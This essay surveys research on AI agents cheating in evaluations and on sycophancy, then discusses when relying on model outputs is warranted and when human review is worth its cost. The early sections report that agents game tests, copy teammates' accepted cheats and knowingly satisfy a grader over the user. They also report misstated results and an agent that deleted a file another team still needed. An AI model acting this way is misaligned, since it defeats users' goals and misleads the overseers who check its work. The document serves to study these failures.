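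The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises with rules about what they may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked tried to cheat at least sometimes, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system that was not the target. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, based on 475 runs per model. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a much higher rate from METR, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one task set.

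The newest figures, from December 2026, are in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios span 11 environments, and cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

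| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the larger gaps are evidence that developers can reduce cheating. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

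A low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's benchmark, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative post, reports that on a different benchmark Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was easy to miss. The numbers in its descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and peralice at first took the grader's warnings for false alarms.

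### What agents do after a cheat succeeds

All these rates are for agents working alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents to test how a colleague's example affects an agent's behavior. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, as in the median example. The instructions were to give test inputs no special treatment, and to stop and explain if the task couldn't be completed as specified. An honest agent could therefore either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

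Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence found only in the teams' instructions, a promise to accept any code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

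When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Every other OpenAI model Vaid tested and two open models showed the same effect to varying degrees. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid also kept the cheat the same and changed its label. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had later overturned the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

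Cheating also spread when nothing in the record was labelled. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary work.

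### Sycophancy and unused inferences

When people grade a model's answers, it can earn approval by telling them what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked chatbots to comment on an argument and added a line saying the user liked or disliked it. The comments on the same argument became kinder or harsher to match. The researchers also found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answers human raters preferred.

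A sycophantic model has to detect the user's view to agree with it. It then uses that information to please her instead of giving her the judgement she asked for. But praise isn't always sycophantic. Some of the people in Kwon's messages wanted recognition, so praising their work was the right response. A test for sycophancy therefore has to make clear that the user wants an honest opinion.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users of agents misbehaving. A language model tagged 328 of them as sycophancy and 217 as reward hacking. Nobody verified the reports or knows how many uninteresting sessions went unreported, so we can't use these counts to estimate how often agents misbehave.

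A model can also fail to use what it has inferred even when there is no approval to gain. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested models on short stories in which somebody lacks a piece of information. In one, a shopper picks up a can of crisps, unaware that the crisps inside are mouldy. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could reliably tell that such a person doesn't know. But it correctly predicted what the person would do next only 49.5% of the time, and correctly judged whether the person's behaviour was reasonable only 15.3% of the time. It apparently judged the shopper as if she had known about the mould.

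When the researchers reminded GPT-4o of its earlier answer and prompted it to reason about what the person knew, those scores rose to 93.5% and 94.7%. So the model could make the inference and use it, but often didn't use it without help. Newer models that reason in writing before they answer may supply the reminder themselves.

### Misreading, hindsight or disregard

An agent that cheats may have misread the request, worked out what the user wanted only when asked afterwards, or understood the request and done something else anyway. A clearer request should fix a misreading, and a reminder like the one in *SimpleToM* might help a model that would otherwise understand too late. Neither would do much for a model that understands the request but acts to satisfy the grader instead.

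Asking a model afterwards can't settle whether it understood the user's intention when it acted. METR's question directed o3's attention to that intention, which o3 may not have considered while planning. Its ten "no" answers show that it could recognise the conflict when asked, but not that it had recognised it earlier. AISI, however, found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often called it allowed. It accepts that some may have genuinely misunderstood the rules.

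Stating the rule more clearly is a better test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three prompts, one without a warning and two with increasingly strict ones. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt. The drop could mean that much of the cheating came from misreading, but the strictest prompt also warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, so it changed the incentive as well as clarifying the request. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more under a warning than without one. Such instructions also had little effect on o3, so misreading is a poor explanation for the cheating that remains.

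Misunderstanding may still explain part of what Vaid found. An agent that sees an accepted cheat could misjudge what the user wants and conclude that the people in charge don't mind cheating. Some agents wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Other agents may have copied a faulty test's answer because they mistook the test for a real requirement. Adding a note to the record that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% in GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither mistake explains why a third of the agents cheated after seeing cheats that the reviewer had nearly always rejected. Those agents probably used the record as a demonstration of how to pass.

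The promise experiment does more to rule out misreading, because its documents set out both what the grader rewarded and what the developer wanted. If the model absorbed both, it broke its promise despite understanding the developer's wishes. peralice's results offer a weaker hint of the same thing. On one task, adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, although the task was unchanged. With the same line, Fable 5.1's cheating fell only from 57% to 53%.

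To tell whether a model disregarded the user's intent or only recognized it afterwards, researchers need evidence from before it acted. The model's written reasoning sometimes provides this. AISI saw models consider whether an action would count as cheating and then take it. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks a late version of o3 for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model almost certainly understood the word "odd", but it reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

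These cases show that models sometimes understand a request and knowingly do something else, but they don't show how often. The researchers picked the clearest examples, and AISI's models often cheated without writing anything about it beforehand. To check whether the hidden states in those runs already represented the user's intent, someone would have to probe them just before the shortcut, as Kwon did just before a reply.

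## Must a model understand its user for reliance on it to be warranted?

Agents that cheat show that a model can understand a request and still fail its user. It also seems possible for a tool to serve its user without understanding them. A pocket calculator represents nothing about the person using it, yet people reasonably act on its answers without checking them. If reliability is enough to justify this for a calculator, it may be enough for a language model too. The experiments on hidden states would then have no bearing on whether anyone should use a model's output without review.

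### Reliability without understanding

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends a view like this for computer simulations. A simulation of an epidemic takes far more steps than a person could check, so scientists could never justifiably believe its result if they had to follow every step first. Durán and Formanek's answer, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup likely, but a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't.

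Goldman doesn't require the believer to have evidence that the process is reliable, so someone who picked a reliable simulation at random could be justified in believing its results. Durán and Formanek do require reasons to think the process is reliable. These can come from checking the program against its equations and against observations, from agreement between differently built models, from the past successes and failures of similar methods, and from expert judgement, which they consider weak on its own. They also want reasons for trusting the checks. Nothing they list requires the program to represent its user. Their account fits warranted reliance better than Goldman's because warrant depends on the evidence available to the user.

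The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that a count of right answers ignores how bad the wrong ones are. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of a face-recognition program that wrongly identifies someone as a crime suspect. For Humphreys, one such error could be reason to stop calling the program reliable, even if its success rate barely changed. Most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). When deciding whether to rely on a program, though, it seems clearer to consider the frequency of its errors separately from their severity. Users should require a lower error rate when the errors are more serious.

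The philosopher Tyler Burge thought that people sometimes need no track record. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The computer checked 1,834 cases, too many for people to check by hand. Some philosophers concluded that the theorem rested on an experiment, because believing it meant assuming that carefully written programs usually give true results. Burge disagreed in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He argued that a mathematician who remembers proving a step yesterday can use it today without first testing her memory, unless she has a reason to doubt it. He thought Appel and Haken could accept their program's result on similar terms, because the program carried out their own reasoning.

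That argument doesn't extend to language models. Appel and Haken could, in principle, say which case their program was checking and how. Nobody can follow a language model's calculations that way, so its users need evidence of how often its answers are right.

Some philosophers think that even excellent evidence of that kind would be incomplete. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that reliability can't explain how human knowledge accumulates unless someone also reflects on the reasons for a belief. That is a fair worry in science, where other people have to build on a result, but it matters less to a user who only wants to free up disk space.

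### Speakers and clocks

The opposing view starts from how people rely on one another. Someone who asks a stranger for directions usually believes the answer without checking the stranger's record. Philosophers call such an answer testimony, which Communications of the ACM explains as one person telling another something, in speech or writing. Burge defended accepting testimony by default. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, he argued that speech is a sign of thought, that thought is a sign of a rational source, and that people can rely on rational sources to present the truth unless something suggests otherwise.

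The default entitlement to believe a speaker doesn't extend to clocks. Burge (1997) argued in *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory* that people aren't entitled to understand a clock's output as an assertion, so the argument from speech to truth doesn't apply. Someone who believes a clock needs other grounds, presumably experience of clocks. A language model produces sentences like a speaker's, and writers disagree about whether it resembles a speaker or a clock.

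The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025) argues that people who assert something stake their reputation on it. Listeners keep track of who was right about what and can question a speaker as a lawyer cross-examines a witness. A model's sentence has no speaker who can be held to account in these ways. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) likewise argues that a model draws on human testimony but lacks the standing of a witness, because no speaker takes responsibility for its output.

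On the other side, *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2026) points out that people already treat many AI outputs as testimony by judging whether they are true, challenging them and citing them as sources. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* defends the term "AI testimony", and *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis, proposes treating AI as if it were a human testifier where appropriate.

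A user can challenge a source without being able to hold it responsible. When Amanda Guinzburg questioned ChatGPT about whether it had read her essays, it responded with more fabrications and faced no consequences. The sceptics seem right about that, but their argument doesn't show that a model must understand its user. Accountability gives speakers a reason to be careful, which makes them more reliable, and it gives listeners someone to turn to after a mistake. A long record can show that a system is reliable even if it has no reputation to protect, and the company that sells it can accept liability for its errors. The argument does show that people shouldn't give a model's fluent answer the trust they give a stranger by default. They need evidence that the model is reliable, as they would for an unfamiliar instrument.

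### What counts as a right answer

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to specify what that evidence should be about. It defines trusting an AI system as believing that the system will keep to an explicit or implicit contract, and accepting the risk that it won't. The contract might be to classify medical samples correctly, or not to discriminate by race. It includes the context, because a classifier can do well on samples like its training data and badly on others.

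Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if it results from the system's ability to do what the user trusts it to do. Someone who trusts a model only because of its polished interface would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse. That trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent.

The keys pressed on a calculator determine what it should output. If someone presses 12 × 7, the correct output is 84, regardless of who they are, what they want it for, or whether they meant to press 12 × 17.

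Nobody can tell whether an agent has correctly carried out the request "sort out my inbox" without knowing what the user wanted. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that engineers traditionally define reliability as the chance that a system will perform its intended function without failing, over a stated time and in stated conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI system's reliability as the extent to which it functions as its developer or user intends. A manufacturer can decide a calculator's intended function for all users, but an inbox agent's intended function changes with each user. So any claim about how reliable such an agent is has to refer to what its users want.

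A system can also score highly on the wrong contract. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from about 1,850 identity photos. It scored 0.954 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found a real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán argues that this still did not justify anyone in believing that a person was a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, not facial features. Similarly, an agent may almost never violate the literal instruction but still often defeat the underlying goal.

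How much a system needs to track intent depends on how much the request leaves open. Let *r* be the request and *i* a possible intent. The system's reliability on that request is

*R = Σᵢ P(i | r) × P(output fits i | i, r)*

A system that responds only to the words of the request treats everyone who sends them alike. If each output can fit only one intent, its best policy is always to serve the commonest, so

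*R ≤ maxᵢ P(i | r)*

Multiplying 12 by 7 leaves nothing open. The ceiling is 100%, and a calculator can reach it with no information about the user.

A sentence usually doesn't fully determine its translation. In French, "you" addressed to one person can be *tu* or *vous*, depending largely on how well the speaker knows the listener. If 70% of the people who enter "Are you coming?" want *tu*, a program that receives only this sentence can't satisfy more than 70% of them. It could do better if it also received the rest of the conversation.

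The request "Sort out my inbox" specifies almost nothing about what the user wants done. One user wants the newsletters deleted, while another wants every message kept and the urgent ones flagged. If 10% of users share the most common wish, a system that sorts every inbox by the same rules will fail at least 90% of them, even if it applies those rules perfectly.

A system can exceed the ceiling only if its output varies with what the user wants, so it needs information about that from earlier messages, files or her answers to questions. Alternatively, the user can specify what she wants through a setting or written rules. A translation program with a switch for formal and informal address doesn't need to infer which one she wants, and an office's detailed written policy for sorting mail makes the inbox job much more like a calculator's because it leaves less to infer.

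Relying on a model is therefore warranted if it reliably gives users what they wanted and there is good evidence that it does. The model doesn't have to represent intent in Harding's sense. A fixed rule, such as using *tu* whenever a message contains a nickname, could raise the success rate without any internal state that represents the friendship. But as requests become more open-ended, it is harder to see how a system could succeed with fixed rules alone.

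### Why competent people are still checked

Understanding the user wouldn't by itself warrant reliance on a model. An accountant may know exactly what a client wants, but auditors still examine the books, because people who understand a task can make slips, lack a skill or have reasons to cut corners. Similarly, a forensic expert who understands a court's question perfectly must still satisfy the US federal rule on expert witnesses, which by Durán's account requires the expert's method to have a scientific basis, verification and known error rates.

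Language models have the same weakness: in *SWE-Clar*, roughly one in ten of the requirements that agents had explained correctly still failed their tests.

### Records that may not carry over

Jacovi and colleagues describe trust based on a system's past behaviour as essentially trust in the evaluation. A good record is useful only if the cases in it resemble future cases, which can be hard to predict.

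Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* raises a version of this difficulty for Goldman's theory, which counts a belief as justified if a reliable process produced it. Any belief comes from many processes at once. In an example from PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism*, someone who believes she is looking at a computer is using vision, vision under favourable conditions, and vision under favourable conditions at that very place and time. These processes may differ in reliability, and the last has occurred only once. The same difficulty arises in choosing which group of cases should supply a probability, where philosophers call it the reference-class problem.

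The agent removed something needed in 4 of 20,000 backup requests, an error rate of 0.02%. Suppose that 200 of those requests came from companies that, like this user's, had recently changed their backup system, and that three of the four failures were among them. The error rate for such companies is then 1.5%, 75 times the overall rate. A narrower class, such as companies that also keep their accounts on the same disk, would resemble her situation more closely but give her less evidence, perhaps no past cases at all.

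*The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) argues that every theory of probability that is useful for guiding decisions faces the reference class problem. Part of the problem disappears if all probabilities are conditional. Companies in general then have one probability of failure and companies that recently changed systems have another, and neither is the single true figure. But the user still has to choose which one to act on. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making predictions about many individuals at once, though they can't solve it for any one of them. A firm that runs the agent on thousands of servers may therefore have a good estimate of its total losses, even though nobody can say which rate applies to one user's disk.

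Choosing the wrong class can lead to serious failures. Engineers reused a software module in the Ariane 5 rocket that had worked properly in Ariane 4. Ariane 5's horizontal velocity was too large to fit in the module's 16-bit number, and the rocket went off course and destroyed itself soon after launch. Durán describes another case, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded in the United States, although critics say that IBM exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best judgement. Durán calls such a system "locally" reliable. In Ruyant's comparison, someone who uses even a very good map of Lisbon to navigate Brussels is misusing it.

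Evidence that a model tracks its user's intent can help a user decide whether the model's record with other people applies to her. An agent that always takes "old" to mean more than thirty days could make no mistakes for users who mean that, but its record with them would be no evidence that it will act correctly for someone who means ninety. If experiments show that the agent's behaviour changes with what users mean, the user has more reason to treat its record with other people as evidence of how it will handle her own requests.

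Evidence from inside the model could help for the same reason. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) objects that a device's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. But Kwon's probes were much less accurate when the test messages differed in warmth from the training messages, and they covered only simple choices in fairly small models. For now, someone deciding whether to let an agent manage her inbox unsupervised would learn more from how it handled a few hundred similar inboxes than from probes of its internals.

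## When is human review worth its cost?

Suppose the user with the untidy inbox has tried the agent on a few hundred similar inboxes and knows roughly how often it fails. To decide whether to read the agent's work before it takes effect, she also has to consider how much harm a failure would do, how many failures she would catch by reading, and how long the reading would take.

### Where failures come from

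A model may misread the request, it may understand the request but not follow it, as when an agent games a test, or it may follow the request and do the work badly. Suppose the model misreads 3% of requests, disregards 1% of those it has understood, and does the work badly in 4% of the remaining cases. Then

*error rate = 1 − 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 7.8%*

A reviewer who compares the output only with the written request will miss misreadings, because a misreading can still fit the words. A colleague who checks the agent's deletions against "Delete the old backups" can't know that "old" meant "from before March". Misreadings account for 3 percentage points of the 7.8% failure rate, so even a flawless reviewer of this kind catches only about 62% of failures.

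That ceiling falls as models get better at the work itself. If bad work dropped from 4% to 0.4%, the error rate would be about 4.4%, and the same flawless reviewer would catch only 31% of failures. The user knows what she meant, so she could catch many of the misreadings by reviewing the output herself, but she would still miss last year's accounts.

### The basic rule

Let *p* be the error rate, *d* the detection rate, *L* the loss that a caught error would have caused, and *c* the cost of a review. Review pays when

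*p × d × L > c*

This rule is the same as the one for asking the user a question, except that it includes the detection rate. Suppose the error rate is 2%, a reviewer catches 40% of errors, and a review costs $10. If an error would cost $500, a review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.4 × $500 = $4, so it isn't worth $10. If an error would cost $50,000, a review saves an average of $400 and is clearly worthwhile. Review breaks even when an error would cost $1,250.

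Ignoring the share of errors that reviewers catch can reverse the decision about whether to review. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the standard cost-loss model, in which a firm should review an answer whenever the probability of an error exceeds *c/L*, the cost of review divided by the loss from an error. If review costs $10 and an error loses $1,000, the threshold is 1%, so the firm should review answers with a 2% error rate. But this threshold is correct only if review prevents every loss. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors saves an average of $8 per answer, which is less than the cost of review, so the firm should skip it.

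Reviewers also introduce errors into some correct outputs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for this by comparing error rates before and after review. In the example, review lowers the rate from 2% to 1.2%. If the reviewer also introduces errors into 0.5% of outputs, the rate after review is about 1.7%, and the break-even loss rises from $1,250 to about $3,300.

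Review costs the reviewer's wages and, in the model of *Queue & AI* (2026), time spent on one draft also delays everything else waiting for the same reviewer. When there isn't time to review everything, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) recommends starting with the outputs where review saves the most, which may not be the ones most likely to be wrong. For example, an output with a 10% chance of a $100 error has an expected loss of $10, while one with a 0.5% chance of a $50,000 error has an expected loss of $250.

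If nothing distinguishes one output from another, the rule is to review either all of them or none. W. Edwards Deming reached a similar result for factories in *Out of the Crisis*. Under certain conditions, a factory minimises its costs by inspecting either every incoming part or none, as SPC for Excel explains in *Inspecting Supplier Material*. Checking a random sample is then mainly useful for estimating the error rate.

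### How long to check

The detection rate also depends on how long the reviewer looks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If an output contains an error, a reviewer who spends *V* minutes finds it with probability

*d(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)*

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Let *R* be the time needed to repair an error that the reviewer finds, and let *L* now be the time that a missed error costs later. A sensible reviewer stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average. That happens when the chance that an undiscovered error remains has fallen to

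*p₀ = κ / (L − R)*

If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600 minutes, then *p₀*, the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile, is about 0.85%. The reviewer should check for about 12 minutes if the model's error rate is 10%, and for less than a minute if it is 1%.

In both cases the reviewer stops checking at the same remaining risk. Under this model, a more accurate AI therefore saves checking time, but just as many errors get through until its error rate falls below 0.85%. Making checking easier improves quality sooner, because a smaller *κ* lowers the remaining risk at which the reviewer stops.

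The result assumes that the reviewer can never finish the search and knows the model's error rate. In an experiment with AI reviewers, Lijo relaxed the first assumption and tested the second. The reviewer could check any of the nine figures in a short financial brief, and its instructions set a cost for each look-up and each missed error. It nearly always checked every figure or none, and it switched between the two close to the break-even error rate. When Lijo told it that 3% of drafts contained an error instead of the true 30%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No wrong figures got through when it knew the true rate.

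Overestimating a model's reliability also wastes more time than underestimating it. In Lijo's search model, with the same 5 minutes to find an error, a reviewer who thinks a very error-prone model is ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, including later losses from missed errors. A reviewer who thinks the same model is ten times less reliable than it is loses about 7 minutes.

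### Doing the work by hand

The basic rule compares an AI's output with and without review, but the person could also do the task without the AI. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker with all three options. If she checks the AI's output and finds an error, she redoes the task herself. Let *a* be the AI's chance of success and *w* the worker's. When she delegates and checks, the chance of success is

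*a + (1 − a) × d × w*

In their main example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Delegation matches manual work when 0.65 + 0.35 × *d* × 0.75 = 0.75, which gives

*d = 0.10 / (0.35 × 0.75) ≈ 38%*

A worker who catches 20% of the AI's errors raises the success rate from 65% to about 70%. This review may well be worth its cost under the basic rule, but she would succeed more often by doing the task herself.

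Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician who read chest X-rays for 38 patients. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases, and the AI did so in 36.8%. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 39.5%. By the formula, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors and would have needed to catch 28% to do as well as when working alone. However, the clinician with the AI's help matched the experts on only one more patient than the AI alone, so the 9% illustrates the method but is weak evidence about clinicians.

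Delegation can still be worthwhile if it saves enough time. The clinician needed about a third less time with the AI. Lijo calculates the trade-off for an experiment that gave consultants a task its designers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 24.5 more errors per hundred tasks, so the AI saved time overall only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than 11.5 / 0.245 ≈ 47 minutes.

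Review also limits how much time an AI can save. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. If an expert reviews every output, even an instant and perfect AI makes the work only 3.7 times faster. *The Checking Problem* (2026) therefore argues that full review suits work such as copying fields out of documents, where checking is much faster than doing. In work that depends on judgement, checking can take almost as long as deciding.

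### Sudden switches, and who bears the loss

In the model of Huang and colleagues, the worker weighs her own effort against her own gains. Success is worth 14 points more to her than failure. Suppose she is so poor at spotting errors that checking isn't worth her effort. Each task she hands over then lowers the chance of success from 75% to 65%, an average loss of 1.4 points, but saves her the effort of doing it.

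If doing a task by hand takes a worker effort worth 1.3 points, she does every task by hand. If it takes effort worth 1.5 points, she delegates every task and checks none. She never splits the work, because each task she delegates brings her the same gain or loss. Slightly more tedious tasks can therefore move her from doing everything herself to passing on everything unread. Huang and colleagues also try an extension in which delegating a larger share of the work brings growing difficulties, which makes the switch more gradual.

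The employer has more at stake than the worker. A success is worth 26 points more to it than a failure, and it bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. When the worker switches at 1.5 points, she gains 0.1 points per task. The employer loses 2.6 points through extra failures and saves 0.45, so it is 2.15 points worse off.

A better AI can make this worse. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. Delegating now loses the worker only 0.7 points, so a worker who used to do the task by hand, and who values the effort saved at 1 point, starts to delegate. Her success rate falls from 75% to 70% because the AI improved, even though she hasn't misjudged anything or been lazy by her own standards.

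Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible, so the example can't show how common those effects are. The conflict arises whenever a worker bears most of the effort and little of the loss. An employer that can observe checking can pay for it directly, which makes harmful delegation less common in the model. Giving workers a larger share of the benefit from success helps with some workers and makes things worse with others.

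### What an average loss hides

The basic rule multiplies the probability of a loss by its size, so a 1% chance of losing $50,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $500. That is reasonable for someone who makes many such decisions and can absorb the bad outcomes, but much less reasonable if one bad outcome would end the business, which could then never earn back the loss. If an action has a 0.1% chance of ruining a company, taking it every working day for a year, or 250 times, creates about a 22% chance of ruin.

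Making the action reversible is often the best protection. With the thirty-day store on the backup server, most mistaken deletions take an hour to undo. But the store has to be out of the agent's reach. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, discusses a database incident in which the live data and the recovery data were exposed to the same failure. A warning in the prompt doesn't reduce what an agent can destroy. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority for one kind of action at a time, so that a good record of editing files doesn't count towards permission to delete them.

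Averages also don't show whether errors will affect many users at once. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same agent and each has a 1% chance of a serious loss this year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms will suffer a loss, and thirty would be extremely unlikely. If one shared flaw in the model causes all the failures, there is a 99% chance that no firm suffers a loss and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten firms in both cases, and a single firm deciding whether to review would calculate the same expected loss.

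The difference matters to whoever has to cover the combined losses. Insurance normally lets a firm swap a small chance of disaster for a predictable premium, which makes it sensible to decide by averages. Without cover, the firm can't treat its worst case as a small annual cost. In Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a thousand losses at once from a shared source. Insurers have begun to withdraw cover, and US state regulators have approved more than 80% of their requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. But Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting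 Their Policies* (2026) reports that most cyber insurers are clarifying their policies instead of adding exclusions, though they have few past claims on which to base prices.

Errors discovered late cost more because other work builds on them in the meantime. Suppose a wrong figure costs $500 to correct on the first day, and each further day adds $50 as people copy it into new reports. After 60 days the loss is $3,500. By the basic rule, the review that saves $4 when someone would notice the error at once saves $28 when no one would notice for 60 days, which is more than its $10 cost. Slow feedback also makes review more expensive, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). It also leaves the user with an error rate that doesn't yet include recent failures.

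Finally, a rule for one output ignores how many outputs there are. If *V* is now the number of outputs, the number of errors that get through is

*V × p × (1 − d)*

If the error rate halves but output triples, the number of errors rises by half. For example, 1,000 outputs with a 2% error rate contain 20 errors, while 3,000 outputs with a 1% error rate contain 30. If the same reviewers read three times as much, they will probably catch a smaller share of the errors. If that share falls from 40% to 20%, the number of missed errors doubles from 12 to 24.

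*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies this argument to courts, patent offices and scientific journals, which can't control how much people send them. Preprint authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. When patent examiners have less time for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Hiring more reviewers doesn't help for long if the work keeps growing at a compound rate. If the work grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers keeps up with it for only 2.6 years.

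The benefit of extra outputs may outweigh the harm from the extra errors that come with them. A firm that produces three times as many useful reports, for example, may accept ten more mistakes. Naito's argument is stronger when the errors harm those who get none of the benefit, such as a company facing an invalid patent.

### Why vigilance gets more expensive

An employee who reviews an AI agent's work may have less reason to read carefully than an owner who reviews her own agent's work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this problem grows as AI improves. When an AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything looks almost as good as one who reads every line, so an employer has to pay more to make careful reading worthwhile. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their "human-AI contracting paradox".

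Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give the mathematics. Suppose the employer can see only whether the final output is right, and pays a bonus *B* when it is. Careful reading costs the reviewer effort worth *k* and raises the chance of a correct output by *p × d*. The reviewer will read carefully only if

*B ≥ k / (p × d)*

With the figures from the basic rule, an effort worth $10 and a detection rate of 40%, the bonus rises as the error rate falls:

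| Error rate | Bonus needed for each correct output | Average saving from review if an error costs $50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $250 | $2,000 |
| 2% | $1,250 | $400 |
| 1% | $2,500 | $200 |
| 0.1% | $25,000 | $20 |

The employer pays this bonus on nearly every output, because nearly every output is right. At an error rate of 2%, review saves $400 for $10 of effort, but the employer would have to pay about $1,250 to get it. An employer who pays this way is better off skipping review when the error rate is below roughly 3.5%, even though review saves more than the $10 of effort at any error rate above 0.05%.

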